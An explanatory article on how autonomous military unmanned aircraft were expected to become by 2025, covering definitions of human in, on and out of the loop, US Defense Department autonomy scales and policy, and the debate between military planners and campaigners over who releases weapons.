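# How autonomous military unmanned aircraft were expected to be by 2025, and who would release their weapons

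## What autonomy means in an unmanned aircraft

An unmanned aircraft, also called an uncrewed aircraft or drone, has no pilot on board. People may fly it by radio from the ground, its own software may fly it, or the two may share the work. Armed forces use these aircraft mostly to watch the ground and to strike targets on it. Those listed in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) ranged in weight from under a pound to over 40,000 pounds.

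From the 1990s on, military planners, researchers and campaigners forecast how much unmanned aircraft would do on their own by 2025. Some expected the aircraft to fly, find targets and attack with nobody involved. Others expected them to fly themselves while a person decided on every shot, and some thought people would still handle takeoff and landing, or even the whole flight. The forecasts are hard to compare, partly because the forecasters meant different things by "autonomous".

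### One aircraft, several jobs

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a function without human input while it does so. A combat flight involves several functions, including taking off and landing, staying on route, responding to engine trouble or radio failure, picking out targets from sensor data, and releasing the weapon. Engineers can automate any one of these without automating the others.

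Following a route is the easiest job to automate. Planners load a list of waypoints, each a position and an altitude, and the autopilot steers from one to the next by comparing the aircraft's actual position with its planned one. Landing needs a more exact fix on the runway and tighter control of the descent. Planners also store a fallback for a lost link, when the radio connection between aircraft and operator fails. Typically the aircraft flies to a safe point and circles until the link returns, or else it flies home. Finding targets is harder, because a warm shape in an infrared picture may be a rocket launcher or a tractor. A computer can release a weapon as easily as a person can, and the difficulty is in deciding whether it should be released.

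An unmanned aircraft replaces the pilot with two technologies, a processor on board and a data link to the ground. The Office of the Secretary of Defense classified aircraft by which of the two they relied on more. It cited the Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, as an example of autonomy, and the Predator, a slower aircraft that a crew flies by remote control, as an example of the "pilot-in-the-loop" approach. All unmanned aircraft of the time used both technologies.

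Software could handle the flying tasks on the list by the late 1980s. In 1988 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the Condor, an endurance aircraft that followed its program from takeoff to landing and whose ground station had no stick or rudder controls. The Department of Defense's 2005 roadmap called this "fully autonomous flight", but its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) defined autonomy more narrowly. Under the 2011 definitions, an automatic system follows a path that someone has laid down for it, correcting for small disturbances, while an autonomous system chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal that people have set. The Condor could manage its backup systems and switch to an alternate runway, but otherwise it ran a fixed program, so by the 2011 wording it was mostly automatic.

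*Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a research test bed for a station controlling several aircraft. The test bed had separate levels of autonomy for four operator tasks: allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. An operator could in principle let the software plan every route while keeping full control of the weapons.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

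Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners use three phrases for the attack itself, and an invented example shows how they differ. An unmanned aircraft is circling over a road at night, looking for a truck that carries an air-defence radar. Its software has just matched a shape on the road to that kind of truck.

With a human in the loop, the software only marks the truck on a screen. An operator looks at the image, checks the truck's position against what she knows about friendly units, and presses a key to fire the missile. If she doesn't press the key, or if the radio link drops before her command reaches the aircraft, the aircraft keeps circling and does not fire.

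With a human on the loop, the software draws the same box and starts a countdown to launch. The operator sees a minibus pull up next to the truck and cancels the attack. If she had been looking at another screen and missed the minibus, the software would have launched the missile when the countdown ended.

With the human out of the loop, the operator has done nothing since she launched the aircraft an hour ago. She sent it towards this stretch of road with settings that let it attack any radar truck it detected there. It detects one and fires without anyone having seen the minibus.

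The flying is identical in all three versions, and perhaps the target-recognition software is too, but they differ in what happens when the human does not respond. An aircraft with a human in the loop does not attack, while one with a human on the loop does, unless its designers have added a rule that the weapon holds fire whenever the link drops. A jammed radio or an exhausted operator therefore leads to a missed target in the first case and the loss of the human safeguard in the second.

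The meanings of these phrases vary. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, covers a revision of US targeting doctrine from April 2026 that defines "human in the loop" systems as those "in which a human initiates actions". The doctrine contrasts them with future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor. In the story of the truck, software initiated the attack by flagging the target and the operator then approved it, so it is unclear which category applies. A Pentagon official commenting on the revision said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the phrase is too imprecise to show what the human would do.

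### What US policy calls an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." The next sentence of the definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) quoted, includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which operators can override but which need no further input to attack. The truck attack therefore involves an autonomous weapon system in both its on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop versions, even though an operator can veto the attack in the first.

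Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two editions and found the definition nearly unchanged. The later edition drops the word "human" before "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

The companion term, semi-autonomous weapon system, means one intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The label depends on who chose the target, however much of the other work is done by software. It may detect and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the chosen ones, time the shot and steer the missile over the last part of its flight. A gunner who picks a tank and fires a self-guiding missile at it has used a semi-autonomous weapon, even though nobody can call the missile back.

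The directive does not cover mines, munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire, or unarmed platforms, however autonomous. A weapon's label matters inside the Pentagon because most autonomous weapon systems need special approval from senior officials, while semi-autonomous ones do not.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that other governments have adopted similar wording, with differences in detail and scope. They call the American definition the most commonly cited and add that there is no universally accepted test for whether an object is a "fully autonomous" weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers updating the existing definitions to replacing them. The wording may well change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy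 in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

### Three ways of counting

Engineers had tried to define levels of autonomy long before the directive. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer can divide up a single decision. The US Air Force Research Laboratory later developed the ten Autonomous Control Levels (ACL) for unmanned aircraft. Both scales run from 1 to 10, so they are easily confused, but their levels do not correspond.

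| Level | Sheridan and Verplank: sharing one decision | Autonomous Control Levels: abilities of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing the computer an instruction to carry out | Remotely guided |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | Real-time health diagnosis |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | Adapts to failures and flight conditions |
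| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Replans its route on board |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Group coordination |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | Group tactical replanning |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job, then reports what it did | Group tactical goals |
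| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only on request | Distributed control |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if its own rules call for a report | Group strategic goals |
| 10 | Whether to act and whether to report are both up to the computer | Fully autonomous swarms |

The loop terms correspond closely to levels on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. Level 5 is a human in the loop, level 6 is a human on the loop, and from level 7 upwards the human is out of the loop. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the computer tells the person after it has acted. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job.

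The ACL ladder has no such correspondence. Levels 1 to 4 describe how well a single aircraft copes with its own faults and changes its own route. From level 5 up, nearly every level's name concerns groups of aircraft working together. On a literal reading, a lone aircraft that took off, found a radar truck and destroyed it with no human involvement could not rank above level 4, while a group of unarmed aircraft that divided up a search area among themselves would rank higher.

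None of the names of the ten autonomy levels mentions releasing a weapon. The 2005 roadmap comes closest in its account of the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme, a planned family of armed jets that was to demonstrate at least level 6. The aircraft were to coordinate their navigation plans and their "weapons allocations", meaning which aircraft's weapon goes to which target. Allocation is a planning step, however, and a person can still decide afterwards whether to fire. The Office of the Secretary of Defense addressed weapons release elsewhere, stating that a ground crew may include a "weapons release authority" and making protected "positive control" of weapons a separate goal. The chart of the ten levels tracks replanning and teamwork, though readers could easily take it for a forecast about killing because its time axis runs to 2025.

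Six years later the Department of Defense printed a shorter scale in its 2011 roadmap, describing it as the one people most commonly referred to. It has four levels:

- Human operated: a person makes all the decisions, though the system may report what its sensors detect.
- Human delegated: the vehicle performs functions such as engine control by itself, but only after a person switches them on.
- Human supervised: the system carries out a wide variety of activities within a task that a person has given it, and either side can start an action.
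- Fully autonomous: people set goals, and the system turns them into tasks and performs them without human interaction.

At the fourth level a person can still step in during an emergency or change the goals, possibly after a long delay. "Fully autonomous" here allows more human involvement than the out-of-the-loop attack on the truck. The scale does not mention weapons either, so it is unclear whether "all decisions" at level 1 and "tasks" at level 4 include firing. The same document recommends "sliding" autonomy, in which the level changes during a flight with the operator's workload, which seems inconsistent with giving a vehicle a single level.

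### The Defense Science Board's objections

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, had already set up a task force on autonomy at the Pentagon's request. The task force finished gathering information in October 2011, the month the four-level scale came out. The Board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy altogether.

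A mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and designers can divide each one between person and computer differently. An aircraft may steer itself and sort its own sensor data while it waits for a human decision on a target. It is then at several levels of autonomy at once, so a single number for the whole vehicle is at best an average. The division also changes during the mission, since takeoff, search and the trip home make different demands. Sheridan's levels described how person and machine were sharing the work at a given moment. In the board's account, later planners misread them as steps of increasing difficulty that a vehicle had to climb.

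The board argued that programme managers who treated the levels of autonomy as milestones bought functions for the vehicle and neglected the operator's displays and tools. The resulting designs were brittle. They performed precisely in situations the engineers had foreseen but poorly in others, and they needed extra staff to fill the gaps. The board also linked more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure that had shown up in friendly-fire deaths. The services were also neglecting functions that already worked, including automatic takeoff and landing, waypoint navigation and automatic return to base after a lost link.

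The logical point seems hard to dispute. The causal claim, that the levels themselves produced the bad designs, is the board's judgement from the programmes and research it reviewed. Rushed wartime purchasing, which the board also blamed, could account for many of the same problems.

The board proposed that designers replace levels of autonomy with the question of who does what at each rank, from the operator of a single vehicle to the mission commander, and in each phase of the mission. Designers would also ask what they give up by dividing the work that way. For instance, a system that carries out its plan very efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer fits the situation.

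The board claimed more than its argument needed when it declared that there are "no fully autonomous systems", any more than there are fully autonomous soldiers, because people supervise every system to some degree. That is a useful reminder for an engineer deciding what to put on a screen, but it is much less helpful on the question of weapons release. The operator who launched the aircraft an hour before it hit the truck did supervise it to some degree, since she chose the area, the time and the type of target, but she had no say about the minibus. The board's claim establishes that a human was involved at some point, not that a human approved the particular attack.

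Despite this advice, Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), several of them at the drone maker Exyn Technologies, proposed yet another scale twelve years later, conceding that each new one since about 2002 had been "adding more straw to the pile".

### Scoring three aircraft

The trouble with single scores is easiest to see with real machines. The MQ-9 Reaper is the armed successor to the Predator. The Global Hawk carries cameras and radar but no weapons. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area for a radar to attack and destroys itself when it strikes. The numbers below are rough placements on the Sheridan and Verplank ladder, with each function rated separately.

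| Function | Reaper | Global Hawk | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff and landing | 1 when a pilot flies it by hand; about 6 with newer automatic software | About 6: software flies, a person watches | 1 for the launch, which a crew orders; it never lands |
| Flying the route | About 6: the autopilot holds the course and the crew can take over | About 6: the crew can change the plan | 7 or above |
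| Reacting to a lost link | 7: it flies a stored route | 7: it flies a stored plan | Does not arise: it needs no link after launch |
| Finding targets | 1: people study the video | 1: people study the images | 7 or above: the seeker matches radar signals to stored types |
| Releasing weapons | 1: the crew fires | None to release | 7 or above: it dives on the radar |

The Reaper is the most dependent on people. Keeping one remotely piloted aircraft on station around the clock takes some 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, plus a continuous high-bandwidth connection, because distant operators must receive the sensor data, assess it and send back instructions. Yet the Reaper does not score lowest in every row. After a lost link it flies itself, just as the Global Hawk does. Automatic landing software raises its top score from 1 to 6 but leaves its bottom score unchanged, so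 the aircraft becomes more autonomous without any change in the control of its missiles.

Whether the Global Hawk or the Harpy is more autonomous depends on the measure. The 2005 roadmap puts the Global Hawk at almost level 3 on the ACL scale because it can diagnose faults in real time and adapt to failures in flight. The Harpy has little need for either ability, since it is a weapon that does not come home. The Predator is near level 2, about one step below the Global Hawk, and its missiles do not affect its rating. The Harpy also seems less autonomous by the 2011 distinction, because detecting a stored type of signal and flying at it is closer to an automatic response than to pursuing a goal in unforeseen circumstances. But the Harpy is the only one of the three that can pick its own target and attack it, which takes remarkably little intelligence.

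The ordering changes again under the US directive. It does not cover the Global Hawk, which is unarmed. It covers the Reaper, which is armed, but not a laser-guided missile the Reaper carries, because the operator steers the missile by hand. A Harpy sent to patrol an area for any radar that switches on fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system. If a crew had already located a particular radar and launched the same Harpy when and where no other radar was likely to be transmitting, they would have a fair case for calling it semi-autonomous.

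## The expectation of full autonomy by 2025

The Harpy can find and attack radars unaided because it can detect their transmissions. People who expected full autonomy by 2025 had in mind far more capable machines that would take a broad order, search for many kinds of target, divide the work among themselves and fire without waiting for approval. Some of them worked for the Pentagon and wanted such machines, while others were campaigners and computer scientists who wanted governments to ban them. The two groups disagreed much less about the technology than about whether it should be allowed.

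### The military case

The boldest dated forecast came from Project Alpha, a group at US Joint Forces Command that examined new ideas in teams of three or four people and took them quickly to decision makers. In 2003 a team led by Gordon Johnson was working on a study called "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop". U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Military Robots of the Future* (2003), a press release, publicised the forecast that networked autonomous robots might be the norm on the battlefield as early as 2025.

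Copies of the study are hard to find. A librarian at the U.S. Naval War College (2014) identified it as Report 03-10 but could not locate it in the Pentagon's technical archive, and by then the command no longer existed. The study's reasoning is still available in the release and in *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an interview article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

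Johnson began by arguing that soldiers under fire take cover, and that when one of them is hit, four or five others may leave the fight to save him. Commanders generally consider a force finished once it has lost 35 percent of its strength, but an enemy would have to destroy every robot to stop a robot force. A commander could send robots against a machine-gun position, lose all of them, and still learn enough to decide whether to send people. Johnson also thought robots would undermine a strategy he attributed to America's enemies, which was to kill a few soldiers a day until the public demanded a withdrawal.

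Most of this would also be true of machines that people steer by radio. A remotely piloted aircraft already keeps its crew out of range, and nobody leaves the fight to rescue it. Johnson's reasons for removing the operator as well were speed and jamming. He believed engineers could already build a machine that locates a gunman to within a metre and shoots back in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve the shot. If an enemy jammed the signals between the machines, some autonomy would still let them finish the mission.

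Opponents described the technology's attractions in nearly the same way. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, listed faster reactions, fewer troops in danger, and long operations in places where remote control would be impossible.

Johnson's forecast was much more cautious than his study's title suggests. He told AFCEA that the robots would not replace people on the battlefield and that their autonomy would vary. His term "tactical autonomous combatants" included supply vehicles and aircraft used only for surveillance. In the command's release, he described them as working "largely autonomously with some limited human supervision", and only at the tactical level, meaning in individual fights rather than whole campaigns. This description is closer to having a human on the loop, supervising the robots, than to having a human out of the loop.

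He also required the robots to serve national security at least as well as people did and to keep soldiers out of danger, so a machine that needed mechanics beside it in a dangerous place would lose much of its purpose. He expected the robots to be cheaper than people and would have reconsidered the idea if they were not.

The forecast has so many qualifications that it would be hard to prove wrong. An army whose robots mostly hauled ammunition could satisfy it, and "as early as 2025" sets an earliest date but no latest one. The team also wanted a Pentagon-level office to coordinate the separate robot programmes of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Johnson worried that progress in military robotics could fall into what he called the "can't do" loop, in which people think a capability is impossible, so nobody writes a joint plan for it. Without a plan there are no joint experiments and no requirements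 for engineers to meet, so the research goes unused and the capability stays impossible. Setting a date only 22 years away was one way to break the loop, which is a reason to read the forecast as advocacy as well as prediction.

Johnson thought long-lasting power supplies were the hardest technical problem. Russ Richards, Project Alpha's director, also cited artificial intelligence, but he expected military culture to be the greatest hurdle because commanders would resist letting machines make decisions. He found this resistance odd, since Patriot air-defence missiles and the automatic guns that protect ships were "already pretty autonomous".

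### Moore's Law for aircraft

Johnson and Richards explained why an army might want such robots. The reasons for expecting them by a particular year are clearer in the Pentagon's planning documents, starting with the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001). Its planners wanted to know when technology would be ready for the missions that regional commanders had asked for. They extended past trends in the performance of engines, sensors, data links and processors over 25 years to estimate when each would reach the level a mission needed.

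The planners called these "Moore's Law-style trends", after Gordon Moore, later of Intel, who observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. The planners put the doubling time at 12 to 18 months. They conceded that the law rested on "historical performance, not physics", but it had held for 35 years and the chip industry based its own plans on it.

The forecast for processors shows how the method works. The planners expected chips to run at one gigahertz, a billion cycles a second, in 2001, and speeds to double every 18 months. At that rate, chips would have reached a terahertz, a thousand times faster, after about ten doublings, or 15 years, in 2016. The planners wrote 2013, which needs a doubling roughly every 14 months. The discrepancy hardly matters now, because ordinary processors in 2013 ran at a few gigahertz; manufacturers had kept adding transistors, but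 clock speeds had stalled.

The planners applied the same outlook to autonomy, which they thought depended mainly on more onboard processing. They placed the Global Hawk between levels 2 and 3 on the Air Force Research Laboratory's ten-level scale. The Navy aimed to demonstrate level 7 by 2008, and the Air Force aimed to demonstrate level 6 by 2007 and level 8 by 2013. Level 8, "distributed control", is two levels below fully autonomous swarms.

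A practical reason for the hurry was a shortage of radio capacity. The planners expected existing and planned communications to meet only 44 percent of the military's projected need by 2010. An aircraft that analyzes its video on board and reports "two trucks, heading north" uses far less capacity than one that sends all its video to the ground. The Office of the Secretary of Defense returned to this argument in its 2005 roadmap, predicting that processors would eventually outpace data links and that aircraft would send down results "for decision making". So the planners still pictured somebody on the ground making decisions, at least for reconnaissance.

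The 2005 roadmap plotted the scale on a chart, with the ten levels on the vertical axis and the years 1955 to 2025 on the horizontal axis. Fully autonomous swarms are the top level. Below it are markers for real aircraft and for the goals of two development programmes. Following the markers' upward trend leads to swarms in about 2025.

The planners compared computers with the pilots they might replace. They estimated that the human brain processes 100 trillion instructions a second and has 100 million megabytes of memory. The best supercomputers of 2005 were within a factor of ten of both figures, and the planners expected Moore's Law to bring processors to the brain's speed around 2015. Memory would take longer, with some estimates that personal computers would match human memory closer to 2030. By then, a processor as fast as the brain should cost about $10,000. The planners also dwelt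 on hardware because the Air Force's laboratory had tried to build a robotic assistant for fighter pilots in the 1980s, and the processors of the day were not good enough.

The planners expected that a robot aircraft could download its equivalent of fighter school in seconds, and this was the strongest part of their argument. An air force has to train every pilot separately, over years, and loses the skill when the pilot retires. If the download worked, one good piloting program would be enough for a whole fleet, and every improvement would reach all the aircraft at once.

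But the same document contains the main objection to its forecast. The planners admitted that nobody knew how many lines of code amounted to thinking, and that software was generally worse than people at recognising patterns, which finding targets depends on. A computer as fast as the brain may still lack a program that can do this.

Senior officers varied in their enthusiasm for the forecasts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005), Lt. Gen. Donald Hoffman, an Air Force acquisition official, argued that any aircraft big enough to carry a pilot might as well have one, because secure radio links would cancel out the savings from omitting the cockpit. Gen. John Jumper, then finishing his term as the Air Force's chief of staff, was willing to give unmanned aircraft the fighter mission once someone had shown that they could match his pilots. The magazine also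 reported that one barrier acknowledged in the roadmap was officials' reluctance to give a machine authority over weapons release, which faster chips would not overcome.

The Pentagon did not present either document as a commitment. The 2001 planners called theirs "descriptive, not prescriptive", an outline of possible paths. Dyke Weatherington, deputy head of the Pentagon's planning task force for unmanned aircraft, told reporters that the 2005 edition did not direct anybody to do anything. That edition did include a schedule for unmanned aircraft to take over missions from crewed ones, including air combat.

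### The sum that gives 2018

Extending the Air Force's goals as a trend puts full autonomy, level 10, around 2018, well before 2025. This assumes the Global Hawk was at level 2.5 in 2000. Reaching level 8 by 2013 then means gaining 5.5 levels in 13 years, or about 0.42 a year, and at that rate the last two levels take another 4.7 years. The Navy's goal of level 7 in eight years means gaining 0.56 levels a year from the same starting point, which puts level 10 in 2013.

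This line starts at a real aircraft but ends at a target that the Air Force had set itself, so only its starting point is an observation. Actual progress had been far slower. Engineers had solved the basic problems of remote control, which is level 1, by the 1950s, and in 2005 the Office of the Secretary of Defense still placed the Global Hawk just short of level 3. That is about two levels in fifty years, or 0.04 a year, and at that rate autonomy would reach level 10 in about 2180. I would not rely on that date either, but this slower rate has at least as good a claim to be the trend.

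The levels also rank abilities without measuring the distance between them. Nothing suggests that the step from level 2 to level 3, which a single aircraft can take, requires the same amount of work as the step from 9 to 10, which concerns whole groups, and "2.5" has no exact meaning on such a scale.

If the laboratory had split level 10 into one level for swarms of ten aircraft and another for swarms of a thousand, the scale would have ended at 11. The same calculation would then have given 2020, more than two years later than the original forecast, without a change in any aircraft. Transistor counts do not have this problem, because ten million transistors are twice as many as five million however anyone labels them.

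The 2001 planners' own figures did not support full autonomy in service by 2025. The planners chose a 25-year horizon partly because a working laboratory capability usually took 15 years to reach the field. By that rule, a level 8 capability demonstrated in 2013 would enter service in 2028. If a laboratory had demonstrated a level 10 swarm in 2018, on the most literal reading of the goals, units would have received it around 2033.

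Computing speed was the part of the forecast that was met. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for about $2,000, performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is about the planners' figure for the human brain, although they counted instructions, which are not quite the same as arithmetic operations. The card arrived five years earlier than they forecast, at a fifth of the price. To match a fighter pilot, an aircraft carrying the card would still need software that can interpret the sensor data, and sensors that pick up enough.

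Brig. Gen. Daniel Leaf, who commanded an American air wing in Italy during the Kosovo war of 1999, had already told the Pentagon what unmanned aircraft would need before they could fly safely alongside crewed ones. They had to be able to gather into formations, adjust their timing when plans changed, and see more than the "soda straw" view their cameras provided. Over Kosovo, commanders had kept the two kinds of aircraft in separate airspace.

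Research spending reflected the same expectation that commercial industry would pay for the hardware. In 2000 the military laboratories had about $1.24 billion of research under way in support of unmanned aircraft. The planners classed one percent of it as information processing, all of it a single $13 million project on video surveillance. That figure understates the work on autonomy, because three other projects with "autonomy" or "autonomous" in their names, totaling $106 million, were listed under aircraft platforms. The planners attributed the small share to commercial industry's dominance in computing. Commercial buyers could be relied on to pay for faster chips, but they had less reason to pay for software that distinguishes a rocket launcher from a tractor.

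Radio interference was another obstacle to swarms. Critics once dismissed plans for uncrewed boats and ground vehicles to launch several drones at once, because the drones' signals would interfere with each other. According to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, better software for communication within the swarm has since changed that. In June 2025 a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center concluded that uncrewed aircraft had become more capable but still needed a human in the loop.

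### The warnings

Campaigners took the forecasts seriously but were more cautious than the planners about dates. In "Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots", Human Rights Watch (2012) discussed future weapons that would choose and fire on targets without human intervention. It cited expert predictions that full autonomy could arrive in 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042, though some thought it could come sooner.

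The report by Human Rights Watch cited a doctrine note by the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) for the possibility of fully autonomous swarms by 2025. The cited page reprints the American ten-level chart, with the time axis extended to 2035. In a footnote, the ministry warned that the chart used a different definition of autonomy from its own. The scale came from an American laboratory and reached the campaign against killer robots through the British note, but some of the caveats were left out.

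The ministry itself expected that automated systems, which follow their programming, would come to do broadly the same things as "self-aware" autonomous ones while being easier to certify and operate. If so, armed forces would have little reason to buy autonomous systems.

Human Rights Watch objected that the weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians. It also expected that nobody would be accountable for the harm the weapons did, which would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. Slijper later warned that fighting between machines would move faster than people could respond, so a minor clash might escalate before anyone could stop it.

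Slijper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that if every armed drone needs an operator, an attack with 10,000 drones needs at least 10,000 trained people. Without that requirement, a small group can launch as many drones as it can afford, which is why Russell called autonomous weapons potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction. Military planners also liked autonomy because it would let fewer people control more aircraft, and in 2001 they were already looking forward to one crew controlling several.

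Russell helped to organise the best-known warning, an open letter released on 28 July 2015 at an artificial intelligence conference in Buenos Aires. Its first signatories included more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) described the deployment of autonomous weapons as "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades", but gave no specific year.

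The signatories' estimate looks much bolder than the 20 to 30 years in the Human Rights Watch report, but they had a simpler machine in mind. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. Such a quadcopter has more in common with the Harpy than with a robotic fighter pilot, and it would count even if it were crude and made terrible mistakes. Engineers could therefore prove the signatories right within a few years without getting anywhere near level 10, while a forecast of robot fighters by 2025 could still be wrong.

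The signatories worried most that autonomous weapons would be cheap. Because the weapons require no rare materials, they expected every significant military power to mass-produce them if one began. They thought the weapons would then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market.

### What each side asked for

Human Rights Watch wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. The campaign soon led to talks between governments. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 countries agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts on the subject the following May. The signatories of the 2015 letter asked for a narrower ban, on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which seems to allow the defensive guns on ships that Richards had mentioned.

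Johnson and Richards had asked the American government for nearly the reverse: a single office in charge of military robots, a shared plan for using them, and an effort to get them onto the battlefield before anyone else. Richards called the prospect of an enemy that fights until its last machine is destroyed "scary", and Johnson was certain that enemies would one day have such machines. He argued that being first would help the United States learn how to counter them.

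Both sides assumed that other countries would follow whichever major power developed autonomous weapons first. The signatories concluded that no country should develop them, and cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as evidence that governments can give up a useful weapon if enough of them agree. Johnson and Richards assumed that some country would go ahead regardless. The weakness in the signatories' case comes from their own best point, that these weapons are cheap. An inspector can look for a uranium plant, but a quadcopter that needs its operator's permission to fire looks exactly like one that doesn't, and the difference may be a few lines of software.

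## The expectation that a human would still decide on weapons release

Other forecasters, many of them in the US Air Force, expected the aircraft to fly themselves and do much of the searching, while a person on the ground or in a nearby cockpit would still decide whether to fire. This view rested on the claim that firing differs from flying in ways better software does not remove. Someone who held it could accept everything the Pentagon's planners wrote about processors and still want a person to approve each attack.

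### An aircraft that takes off without a target

In late 1995 the Air Force asked some of its most promising mid-level officers, along with members of other services, to imagine the "most stressful" situations the country might face three decades later. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the results in *Air Force 2025* in December 1996. One of the study's papers, "Strikestar 2025", proposed an unmanned aircraft for strike, reconnaissance and electronic warfare. According to Aviation Week's *Strikestar 2025 to Combine F-117 Stealth, UAV Range*, it was to be as hard to detect as the F-117 attack jet and have the long range of an unmanned aircraft. The officers expected the Air Force to need it critically within a few decades. This was a bold forecast, since the Air Force did not fire a missile from a Predator until 2001.

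Range and endurance affect who decides to fire. When a ship launches a cruise missile, a person has already chosen its target. A strike aircraft that can stay near the enemy for many hours is useful because it can take off before anyone knows what it will attack. A person or software must then choose the targets during the flight.

### Telling a launcher from a tractor

One reason to leave the choice to a person was that software identified targets badly. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) explained that most recognition software compared sensor readings with stored templates of the expected target, which became slower and harder with every new type of target and change of surroundings. Many programs also focused on military equipment, so they were little help in identifying a fighter in a pickup truck. The Air Force also expected enemies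 to find ways to fool the software.

Even good software can flag more harmless vehicles than targets when targets are rare. If ten rocket launchers were hidden among 2,000 other vehicles, software that found nine of the launchers and mistook one in a hundred of the other vehicles for a launcher would flag nine launchers and 20 harmless vehicles. If it fired at everything it flagged, fewer than one attack in three would hit a launcher.

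Suppose an operator now checks each flagged vehicle. She approves 95 percent of the real launchers and wrongly approves one in ten of the others. On average she attacks between eight and nine launchers and two harmless vehicles, so about four attacks in five are correct. She also wrongly rejects about half a launcher on average. To match her accuracy without her, the software would have to mistake only one harmless vehicle in a thousand for a launcher, a tenfold improvement.

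The benefit of human approval depends on the operator and the software making different mistakes. If she sees only the cropped picture that misled the software, she may make the same mistake, and her approval adds much less. She also needs time to look, and one person may struggle to keep this up for hours while watching several aircraft.

The difficulty of identifying targets is the reason for keeping a person that is most exposed to technical progress, and the tenfold improvement would remove it. The other reasons would remain, because they concern what happens after everyone agrees that the vehicle is a launcher.

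### Who answers for the shot

Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and call off an attack if they can expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software might count the people in a picture quite accurately, but the target's value is harder to judge because it depends on facts that are not in the picture. For example, a truck carrying an air-defence radar is a much more valuable target an hour before a bombing raid than an hour after it, and the people who know about the raid are at headquarters.

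A commander could give the software a target's value in advance by allowing it to attack radar trucks until the raid is over. This would work in some cases, but she would be weighing an average radar truck against the average number of bystanders, rather than this truck against the minibus that has just pulled up beside it. The rules require care from the people who plan and order attacks, but do not require a person to approve every shot. The legal argument for having a person release weapons is therefore strongest where civilians come and go, and weak in an empty stretch of ocean.

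In 2009, the U.S. Air Force listed accountability among its unsettled questions, and its planners wanted political and military leaders to decide who would be responsible when a machine made a mistake. If an operator has approved a shot, investigators can find out who she was, what she saw and who gave her the order.

Even under that arrangement, it could be unclear who was responsible for a mission. Crews flew Predators and Reapers from control stations far from the fighting, and the same crews sometimes supported more than one regional commander. The planners warned of legal trouble if a mission failed and an investigation traced the cause to whoever had assigned the task. A commander who had only lent the crews might be responsible for an operation he was not running. The planners proposed agreements and new command arrangements as remedies, none of which involved software.

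Autonomy would spread responsibility further. The same planners expected engineers to program new tactics directly into the aircraft, which would move some air combat skills from the flight line to programmers' offices. A programmer who decides how large a vehicle must be to count as a truck takes part in every later attack on a truck, though probably nobody would question her about any one of them.

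The remaining reason was that commanders would first have to trust the aircraft. U.S. Air Force planners thought unmanned aircraft would need nearly as much trust as human crews, and would earn it in small steps. They wanted commanders to set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of a mission, much as commanders already set rules of engagement for their troops.

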